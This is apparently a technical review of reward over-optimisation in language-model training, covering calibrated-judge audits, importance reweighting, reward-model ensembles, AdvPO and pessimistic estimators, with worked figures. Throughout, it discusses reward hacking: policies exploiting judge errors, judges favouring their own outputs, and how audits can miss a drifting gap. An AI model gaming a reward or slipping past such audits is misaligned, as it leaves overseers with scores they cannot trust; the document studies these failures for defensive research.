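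A pass means little if the sample is too small to detect the gap. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample of the benchmark data in which the labels had a standard deviation of 0.23 and a correlation of 0.39 with the judge's scores. These figures imply that the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.21. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit with 100 labels would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.06, and an audit with 50 labels would have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.08. A policy with a smaller gap would often pass. The current version of the *CJE* software library includes "inconclusive" as a possible audit result.

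The library labels an estimate "borrowed calibration" if the policy has no labels of its own. In an invented example in the documentation, the labelled policy's interval is 0.696 to 0.876, and the unlabelled policy's is narrower, at 0.766 to 0.882. The narrower interval doesn't account for the chance that the calibration does not transfer to the unlabelled policy. The documentation also lists two assumptions that the software cannot check: the labels are a properly drawn random sample, and the judge and its instructions stay the same.

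A transport gap can arise even if the policy doesn't exploit the judge. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, and half of the starting policy's responses are good. Calibration then maps a pass to 0.73 and a fail to 0.22. Suppose training makes 80% of responses good while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now passes 70% of responses, so the calibrated average is $0.7 \times 0.73 + 0.3 \times 0.22$, or about 0.58, and the transport gap is $0.80 - 0.58 = +0.22$. The calibration understates the improvement because it is based on the old share of good responses.

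An older correction avoids this problem by assuming that the judge's error rates stay constant. It subtracts the false-pass rate from the observed pass rate and divides by the difference between the true-pass and false-pass rates: $(0.70 - 0.30)/0.50 = 0.80$, the correct value. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 preference pairs. When calibration and test data had the same balance of outcomes, CJE's intervals were nine times narrower. When they shifted the share of positive labels in the calibration data to 30% or 70%, against about 51% in the test data, CJE's estimates were off by 0.14, while the older method's error stayed below 0.01. But the older method would fail if training changed the judge's error rates, as happens when a policy learns to exploit the judge's errors.

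### The Arena benchmark

The main benchmark uses 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. The base policy is Llama 3.3 70B. The "clone" policy differs from it only in its random seed, the "premium" policy uses Llama 3.1 405B, and another policy has a system prompt about choosing the best response from parallel universes. The "unhelpful" policy has instructions to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano is the judge, and GPT-5 provides the labels using the same grading instructions.

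The table averages over sample sizes from 500 to 5,000 and label shares from 5% to 100%. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value. For the two calibrated methods, it comes from a corrected rerun reported in the library's documentation. The methods in the last two rows reweight the base policy's responses instead of scoring new ones.

| Method | Typical error | Policy pairs ranked correctly | Coverage |
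|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 90.9% | 0% |
| Calibrated on score | 0.022 | 91.8% | 93.9% |
| Calibrated on score and length | 0.026 | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Reweighted, raw weights | 0.160 | 38.3% | 98.3% |
| Reweighted, smoothed weights | 0.025 | 47.1% | 99.1% |

Calibration on the score cut the error by almost three quarters but hardly changed the ranking. Most of the improvement in ranking came from adding response length to the calibration. The rankings include all five policies, so four of the ten pairs involve the unhelpful one, which the judge can easily tell apart from the others. The paper's error and coverage figures exclude that policy because it was designed to violate the assumption that calibration transfers. Coverage near 95% therefore applies only to policies for which the calibration holds.

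Using all the prompts, but labels for only 5% of the base policy's responses, CJE ranked 99% of pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan put the cost for five policies at $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling everything, a 14-fold saving. The saving for a single policy is 8.8-fold. Neither figure includes the cost of audits. At the same prices, auditing the other four policies with 50 to 200 labels each would add $0.44 to $1.76, reducing the 14-fold saving to between 9-fold and 12-fold.

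The clone, premium and parallel-universe policies passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, which means the calibrated reward overrated it by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper gives the policy's corrected value as about 0.48, but this is probably the value before correction. In Sood's sample, the unhelpful policy's labels averaged 0.645 below the base policy's on the same 20 prompts. Since the base policy's value is about 0.75, the unhelpful policy's should be near 0.11. Subtracting 0.31 from 0.48 gives 0.17, which is much closer to that estimate than 0.48 is. The unhelpful policy ranks last with either value.

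Sood's figures also suggest that the calibration failed there because few labels were available at the low scores that unhelpful responses tend to get. The judge gave 86% of the base policy's responses a score of at least 0.85. Training against the judge instead pushes scores up, into a range where there are many labels but the scores distinguish poorly between responses. In Sood's sample, 61% of the scores were exactly 0.85.

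A policy meant to do well can also fail the audit. Landesberg and Narayan repeated the test on 257 programming problems, where unit tests provided the true reward. GPT-4o mini judged solutions from several policies, including its own. The calibration, fitted on GPT-4o's solutions, overrated GPT-4o mini's solutions by 0.065, and GPT-4o mini failed the audit. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the error to the judge favouring its own solutions, a risk whenever a policy and its judge come from the same model.

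### Why reweighting old responses failed

Sampling and scoring new responses for every policy costs money, so Landesberg and Narayan also tried to reuse the base policy's responses. Importance weighting gives each of these responses the weight $W = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The weighted average reward equals the new policy's expected reward, provided the base policy could have written everything the new one writes.

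The weights become extreme for long texts because each is a product of one ratio per token. For the premium policy they spanned 130 orders of magnitude. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, $(\sum W)^2/\sum W^2$, which equals the number of responses if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single response dominates. The effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample for every policy except the clone. The clone's weights should all have been 1, but it reached only 26% because the hosting service reported unreliable probabilities.

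The researchers then smoothed the weights by making them a monotone function of the judge's score with an average of 1. The effective sample size rose to between 82% and 99%, but the method still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A high effective sample size means that the weights are nearly equal, but they can still be wrong. Setting every weight to 1 would give a perfect effective sample size, but the estimate would just be the old policy's average reward. The smoothed weights were also close to 1. For the parallel-universe policy, an effective sample size of 95% implies a standard deviation of only about 0.22 around that average.

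Better probabilities would not have solved the problem. Take a set of responses that the new policy writes with probability $\alpha$ and the old one with probability $\beta$. Landesberg and Narayan prove that the standard error of an importance-weighted estimate is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the label noise in that set, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute probability within it. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.01, the bound is at least nine times $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Small differences per token accumulate, so $\beta$ shrinks exponentially with length. In simulations with exact weights and moderate policy changes, the old policy's coverage of the new policy's typical responses fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The current library no longer supports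 reweighting.

An audit needs new responses. The transport gap is a weighted average of the starting policy's residuals, so in principle it could be computed from the old labels, but for responses of ordinary length the weights would again be too extreme.

### Auditing a policy during training

None of the benchmark's policies had trained against the judge. They differed in size, seed or instructions, and their responses had not been selected for high scores. Three of them passed the audit, but this is weak evidence that a calibration would stay accurate after a policy trained against the judge. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, makes the general point that a correlation between a surrogate and its target does not establish that improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure increases.

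The labels were also model scores, so an audit against GPT-5 cannot detect errors that GPT-5 shares with the judge. The policies that learned to refuse requests showed how large shared errors can become. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that a system can learn to exploit any safeguard built into an automatic evaluator, including an ensemble of judges, and that only human judgement stays outside the optimisation loop. CJE also works with human labels. The library's documentation reports a test on 29,511 physician-graded records from HealthBench, in which two judges were overconfident by 24.5 and 13 percentage points. With 5% of the labels, the calibrated estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the full result. This test also involved no training against the judges.

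The audit tests the average residual, so opposite errors can cancel. A policy passes if the calibration underrates 80% of its responses by 0.10 and overrates the other 20% by 0.40, even though training could exploit the overrated responses. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter version that tests the residuals separately in ten score ranges. This version would still miss errors that cancel among responses with similar scores, or that affect only one kind of prompt.

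The policy gradient also depends on differences between responses to the same prompt, which a judge can score poorly even when its averages are accurate. Landesberg applied CJE's calibrations to five judges on related Arena data. Isotonic calibration raised the overall correlation with the labels by about 23%, but the benefit of picking the top-scoring response per prompt fell by 0.3 percentage points. Adding response length raised this benefit by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but agreement with the labels on which of two responses was better fell by 3.7 points. A pilot came closer to GRPO's setting, with four responses per prompt from a single policy. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best response only 27.4% of the time, against 25% for random choice. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so this result is only suggestive.

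Passing an audit also does not guarantee that the next update will pass, because the transport gap can be near zero and still be changing quickly. In the three-response example with one shared parameter, the gap is −0.03 at $t = 0.5$, and an audit with 200 labels would miss it about 60% of the time. At $t = 1$, near the peak of the true reward, an audit with 200 labels would detect the gap 97% of the time, but one with 50 labels would detect it only about half the time. A developer who audits at $t = 0.5$ and then not until $t = 2$ could pass the first audit and lose all the gains from training by the second.

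More frequent audits shorten these intervals but cause more false alarms. Even if the calibration held throughout, 20 independent audits at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one failure. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but each audit then needs more labels to detect the same gap. After a real failure, recalibrating on the current policy's responses brings the gap back to about zero for that policy. It does not make the slope zero, so the gap can reopen as soon as training resumes. The next audit also needs labels that the developer did not use for recalibration.

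## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward: reward-model ensembles

An audit needs new labels for every policy it checks, whereas reward-model ensembles are meant to give a warning during training without any new labels. A developer trains several reward models for the same task and scores each response with all of them. If the models make different mistakes, their scores will agree on ordinary responses and differ on responses that some of them get wrong. The developer can then lower the reward wherever the scores disagree.

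### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of one response into a single reward. The first takes their mean $\bar R$, and the second takes their minimum. The third subtracts a multiple of their variance:

$$\bar R - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar R)^2.$$

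Suppose an ensemble has ten members. Eight give a suspicious response a score of 2 and two give it −1, while all ten give an ordinary response a score of 1. The table also includes a rule that subtracts one standard deviation.

| Rule | Suspicious response | Ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.20 | 1.00 |
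| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on the mean favours the suspicious response, and training on any of the other rewards favours the ordinary one. Those more cautious rewards prevent a mistake if the two members that disagree with the rest are right, but steer the policy away from a better response if the other eight are right.

Subtracting standard deviations gives the reward the form of a lower confidence bound. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, while the variance has squared units. If every score doubles, the suspicious response's reward rises from 0.20 to 0.40 under the standard-deviation rule but falls from 0.68 to −0.08 under the variance rule. A developer using the variance rule therefore has to retune $\lambda$ whenever the scale of the scores changes. The variance rule also penalizes small disagreements less and large ones more. With the multipliers in the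 table, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.02 under the variance rule and by 0.2 under the standard-deviation rule, while a standard deviation of 4 lowers it by 8 and 4, respectively.

Neither rule gives a true confidence bound, because the amount the ensemble members disagree need not match how far they are from the true reward. A developer could use labels to choose a multiplier that puts 95% of labelled responses above the bound, but that guarantee would hold only for the policy that wrote those responses. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that output upper and lower bounds, and grades them on calibration as well as accuracy.

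The minimum is also sensitive to constant offsets between reward models. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between a model's scores for the same prompt, so all of those scores can shift by a constant. These shifts are harmless when the ensemble takes the mean, but when it takes the minimum, the member with the lowest constant may supply it for every response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

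### Members that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator, which labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on identical data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each ensemble member in the main experiments had 44 million.

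With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the final gold score was higher for ensembles than for the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean still did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

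With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance rule. The larger increase suggests that training on the mean moves a policy towards responses on which the members disagree. The smaller increase is weaker evidence of safety, because the variance rule directly rewards the policy for reducing disagreement, which it can do by avoiding errors or by finding responses that every member overrates.

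### Members that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested whether ensembles with more varied members would work better. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for every task and size. They compared finetune ensembles, whose five members share one pretrained model, with pretrain ensembles, whose members each come from a different one. They evaluated the resulting policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences.

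The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The three-billion-parameter models for summarisation averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they did not. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21, while the scores from other models rose by 1.96 if they shared its pretraining and 1.68 if they did not. Models with the same pretraining therefore probably shared some of the errors that had influenced the choice.

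Pretrain ensembles, whose members are more varied, also selected better summaries. The evaluator rated the best of 64 summaries above the starting policy's output on 85.3% of prompts with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. More cautious rules did not improve on the mean. Subtracting a standard deviation gave 87.2% for the finetune ensemble and 89.5% for the pretrain ensemble, and taking the minimum gave 86.8% and 88.3%.

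Reinforcement learning moved the policies further. The table shows the evaluator's average score on a dialogue task after training with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). The columns give the weight of the KL penalty.

| Training reward | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
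| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every policy scored lower at the weakest penalty than at a penalty of 0.05, so none of the ensembles eliminated over-optimisation. The policy trained on the mean of the pretrain ensemble lost the least. Subtracting a standard deviation helped the finetune ensemble at the two weaker penalties but hurt the pretrain ensemble at all three.

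With larger reward models, the T5 evaluator's scores showed no such decline for pretrain ensembles. However, the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and may have shared their errors. Scores from Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator's scores did.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for output patterns that training had exaggerated. On the dialogue task, about half of the trained policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Pretrain ensembles prevented none of this, because their members all scored the changes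 as improvements.

This agreement comes partly from shared data. In the summarisation data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, so reward models learn to favour length whatever their seed, and similar models tend to extrapolate that preference in the same direction. Changing the seed affects only what the data leaves undetermined, and a different pretraining run on text from the same source may not change much more.

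Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. Suppose each of $k$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. If the members have no separate offsets for a prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{variance among members}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho).$$

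With five members, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the error variance of the mean is 0.68 and the expected variance among the members is 0.32. If $\rho$ rises to 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the expected variance among the members falls to 0.08, so the members disagree less even though their mean is less accurate. Adding members cannot reduce the error variance below $\rho\sigma^2$.

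The scores alone also cannot reveal an error that all members share. Adding any function of the response to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing shared error from real quality therefore requires outside evidence, such as labels.

LLM judges share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges ($9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item.

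Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study a policy trained on the mean of $k$ reward models drawn independently from one distribution. Assuming that training reaches the exact exponential tilt, they prove that the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the distribution's average, with the difference shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Independent errors average out as $k$ grows, but the policy can still exploit any bias in the distribution's average. The bound can be very loose when the KL penalty is weak. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, its worst-case constant is about five billion.

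The members of an ensemble may have even more in common when it is designed to use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a reward model three output layers on top of one shared network. This reduced over-optimisation compared with standard PPO, but the three scores can differ only in how they weight the same features.

### AdvPO: one worst case for the whole policy

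Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. The model's last step is linear. It turns a response into a vector $e$, called an embedding, and computes the score $\phi \cdot e$ with learned weights $\phi$. Let $M$ be the sum of $e e^\top$ over all responses in the training data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a score is then

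$$b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},$$

where $b$ sets the confidence level. It is large when the embedding points in a direction that is rare in the training data, so it can flag an unusual response on which every member of an ensemble would agree. The measure takes the embedding for granted, however. The theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network, and the true reward must be nearly linear in the embedding.

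Subtracting this uncertainty from each response separately assumes the worst plausible weights for every response, even if no single set of weights is worst for all of them. The method, AdvPO, instead finds the one set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy's average reward. This is never more pessimistic than separate subtraction, because the minimum of an average cannot be lower than the average of the minimums. For example, suppose $M$ is the identity matrix, $b = 0.5$, and a policy writes two responses equally often, with embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The separate penalties average 0.5. The average embedding is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the joint penalty is about 0.35.

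AdvPO also subtracts the reward of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. If $g$ is the policy's average embedding minus the average reference embedding, the penalty becomes $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$. This is zero when the averages match, so a policy can stay close to good references without being penalized. But unusual responses also go unpenalized if their embeddings cancel out in the average.

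Zhang and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models and had GPT-4 and human annotators compare their responses. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 36% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| PPO with an ensemble variance penalty | 43% / 31% | 77% / 20% |
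| AdvPO without reference responses | 37% / 31% | 74% / 17% |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage came from the references. The comparison with ensembles also doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure. The ensemble had three members of three billion parameters each, to keep its total size close to that of AdvPO's single reward model, so each member was probably less accurate than that model.

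### Deriving the rules from an adversary

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules of Coste and colleagues are versions of one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score a probability of $1/k$. An adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to lower the expected reward, but must pay for the change:

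$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\Big\}.$$

The solution mirrors that of the KL-penalised training problem. Define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\, e^{-r/\beta}/C$, with $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{Q}{p} = \log\frac{Q}{Q^*} - \frac{r}{\beta} - \log C.$$

Averaging over $Q$, multiplying by $\beta$ and adding $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]$ turns the adversary's objective into $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log C$. The adversary minimises this by choosing $Q = Q^*$, so the pessimistic reward is

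$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1 - r/\beta$, and the formula approaches the mean. For small $\beta$, write $d_i$ for the amount by which member $i$'s score exceeds the lowest score, $R_{\min}$. Then

$$\tilde r = R_{\min} - \beta \log \frac{e^{-d_1/\beta} + \cdots + e^{-d_k/\beta}}{k}.$$

The average inside the logarithm lies between $1/k$ and 1, so the second term adds at most $\beta \log k$, and the formula approaches the minimum as $\beta \to 0$. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$. The pessimistic reward is therefore exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

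The earlier suspicious response, with eight scores of 2 and two of −1, shows how much the normal approximation matters. Its mean is 1.4. Hahami and colleagues use the sample variance, which divides the sum of squared deviations by nine instead of ten and equals 1.6 here.

| $\beta$ | Exact value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
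| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

At $\beta = 1$ the exact value is $-\log(0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2\,e) = 0.43$. The adversary has raised the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%. The approximation is too high here because it ignores the scores' downward skew. At $\beta = 0.2$ it is far too low and falls below every member's score, whereas the exact value always lies between the minimum and the mean.

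The approximation can even fall when one member's score for a response rises. Suppose nine members give a response 0 and the tenth raises its score from 0 to 10. At $\beta = 1$, the exact value rises from 0 to 0.11, but the approximation falls from 0 to −4.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. By default, they set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two can differ. With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, this default gives $\lambda = 50$, whereas Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for best-of-$n$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ in a PPO experiment. At $\lambda = 50$, the approximation gives the suspicious response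 a score of −78.6, while the exact formula gives −0.98, almost the same as the minimum.

The derivation does not show that pessimism is right. If $p$ correctly described a developer's uncertainty, maximising the expected true reward would mean using the mean. The same paper gives a Bayesian derivation that reverses both signs, to $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the suspicious response's reward to 1.79 at $\beta = 1$. Pessimism protects against errors in $p$, but only if $p$ contains some sign of the error. If all ten members score a bad response at 2, its pessimistic reward is 2 for every $\beta$. The paper is theoretical and includes no training experiment.

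### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Pessimism has guarantees when its bounds are valid and the training data covers good behaviour, but recent experiments have had mixed results. The most favourable result comes from simple environments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward in proportion to uncertainty about the reward model and about people's preferences. This cut reward hacking by 93.6% in GridWorld, where an agent moves between squares on a grid and has far fewer ways to exploit a reward than a language model does.

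For language models, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates from either ensembles or prompted models in policy optimisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a lower confidence bound to best-of-$n$ sampling. Its uncertainty measure is meant to be small on the policy's typical responses and large on atypical ones. Such a measure could catch an error that all reward models share, if the response is unusual enough, but it could also penalise an unusually good answer. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy unchanged, so what counts as typical stays fixed, whereas reinforcement learning can make exploits typical.

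Afrin and Shihab found no clear benefit from combining reward models cautiously instead of averaging them. They sampled 32 answers from a small language model for each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used five reward models to select one. For 44 problems, at least one of the answers was correct. Selecting by mean reward gave a correct answer on 12 problems, while selecting by minimum reward or with an uncertainty penalty each gave 13. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 points on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. This study again tested only selection and did not train the policy on the reward.

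When ensemble members disagree about a response, some developers send it to a stronger judge instead of lowering its reward. Both methods miss errors on which the members agree. To find those, a developer needs labels on responses chosen without regard to disagreement, such as a random audit sample.

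## A pessimistic estimator with a proof: Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

Support for ensemble penalties comes mostly from experiments. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, for a simpler kind of evaluator, pessimism can work where training on the best estimate fails. The proof requires that the true reward has the assumed form, the margin for uncertainty is wide enough, and the data cover a good policy.

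### The estimator

Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The feature vector $\phi$ is known and fixed, like the embedding in AdvPO, and the $d$ parameters $\theta^*$ are unknown. People choose between pairs of responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the parameter vector that makes the observed choices most probable.

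Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_0))(\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_0))^\top$ over the $n$ compared pairs. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \le f, \qquad f \propto \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences over the compared pairs. It can be small even if the estimate is badly wrong about differences that few pairs tested.

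All parameter vectors within this distance of $\hat\theta$ form a confidence set, which is widest in the directions with the least data. Like AdvPO, the pessimistic method gives each policy its lowest average reward over the set:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta \cdot g_\pi - f \sqrt{g_\pi^\top \Sigma^{-1} g_\pi}.$$

Here $g_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector $v$. The method then chooses the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

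The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. Huang, Zhan and colleagues, whose method is described below, cite Jin, Yang and Wang's *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) among the works that proved pessimism robust in simplified settings.

### An accurate estimate that leads to a bad policy

The counterexample has four responses and two features that matter, whose true parameters are −1 and 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C.

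B is worse than C, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still wins that one comparison with probability 27%. If B wins, maximum likelihood sets the first parameter to about 1.36, the largest value allowed by the model's limit on parameter size. The table shows this case for $n = 10{,}000$, with the second parameter estimated exactly and a margin of $f = 4/\sqrt n = 0.04$.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Pessimistic reward |
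|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −2.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −2.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The estimate is accurate by the measure above, with a root-mean-square error of 0.024. Yet the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimate, chooses A and loses 1.0 compared with D. More comparisons of A with B would not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

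The pessimistic policy chooses D. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin would be 0.126 and D's bound would be −0.03, so the policy would choose C, at a loss of 0.1.

### The guarantee and the coverage it needs

Let $J$ be a policy's true average reward relative to the reference, $\pi^*$ a good policy and $\hat\pi$ the pessimistic choice. The loss splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

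The middle part is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The last is at most zero if the confidence set contains $\theta^*$, since $\hat J$ is then a true lower bound. Only the first part remains, and it is at most twice the margin subtracted from $\pi^*$. For D in the table, that is 0.08.

The guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover one good policy. Other policies can be highly uncertain, because a wide margin keeps the method from choosing them. Greedy selection can choose any policy whose reward is overestimated. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic method's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor at a given level of coverage.

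Coverage here means coverage of features. D never appears in the data, but comparisons of A with B measure the one feature that separates D from C.

The bounds also depend on the choice of reference. The table uses $v = 0$, the features of C, so each bound is on a response's advantage over C. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here would be B's. Relative to B, the bound is 0.06 for A and below −2 for C and D. The pessimistic policy would then choose A whichever way the single comparison went. The theorem still holds, but D's coverage term rises from about 1 to about 100, which makes the guarantee useless. Pessimism protects a policy relative to its reference, so the reference should be something the developer already knows to be acceptable.

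### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The method is hard to apply directly to a neural network, and Zhu and colleagues regard a practical substitute as keeping the policy close to its starting point. The usual KL penalty does this without needing features or a confidence set. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

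Suppose that, under the starting policy, the evaluator overrates a response by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t \ge 1$. The average error is then 2. For a given $t$, a new policy raises the share of responses with errors above $t$ to $5/t$, without changing the relative probabilities of responses on either side of $t$. The last column shows the largest possible increase in average error at the same KL divergence if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.

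| $t$ | Share above $t$ | KL divergence | Increase in average error | Largest increase with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.262 | 9.9 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.038 | 10.0 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

The policy gains 10 points of evaluator score while its KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the average true reward does not change. Replacing 5 with a larger number gives a larger gain, and the KL divergence still approaches zero, so no penalty weight $\beta$ is high enough to prevent this.

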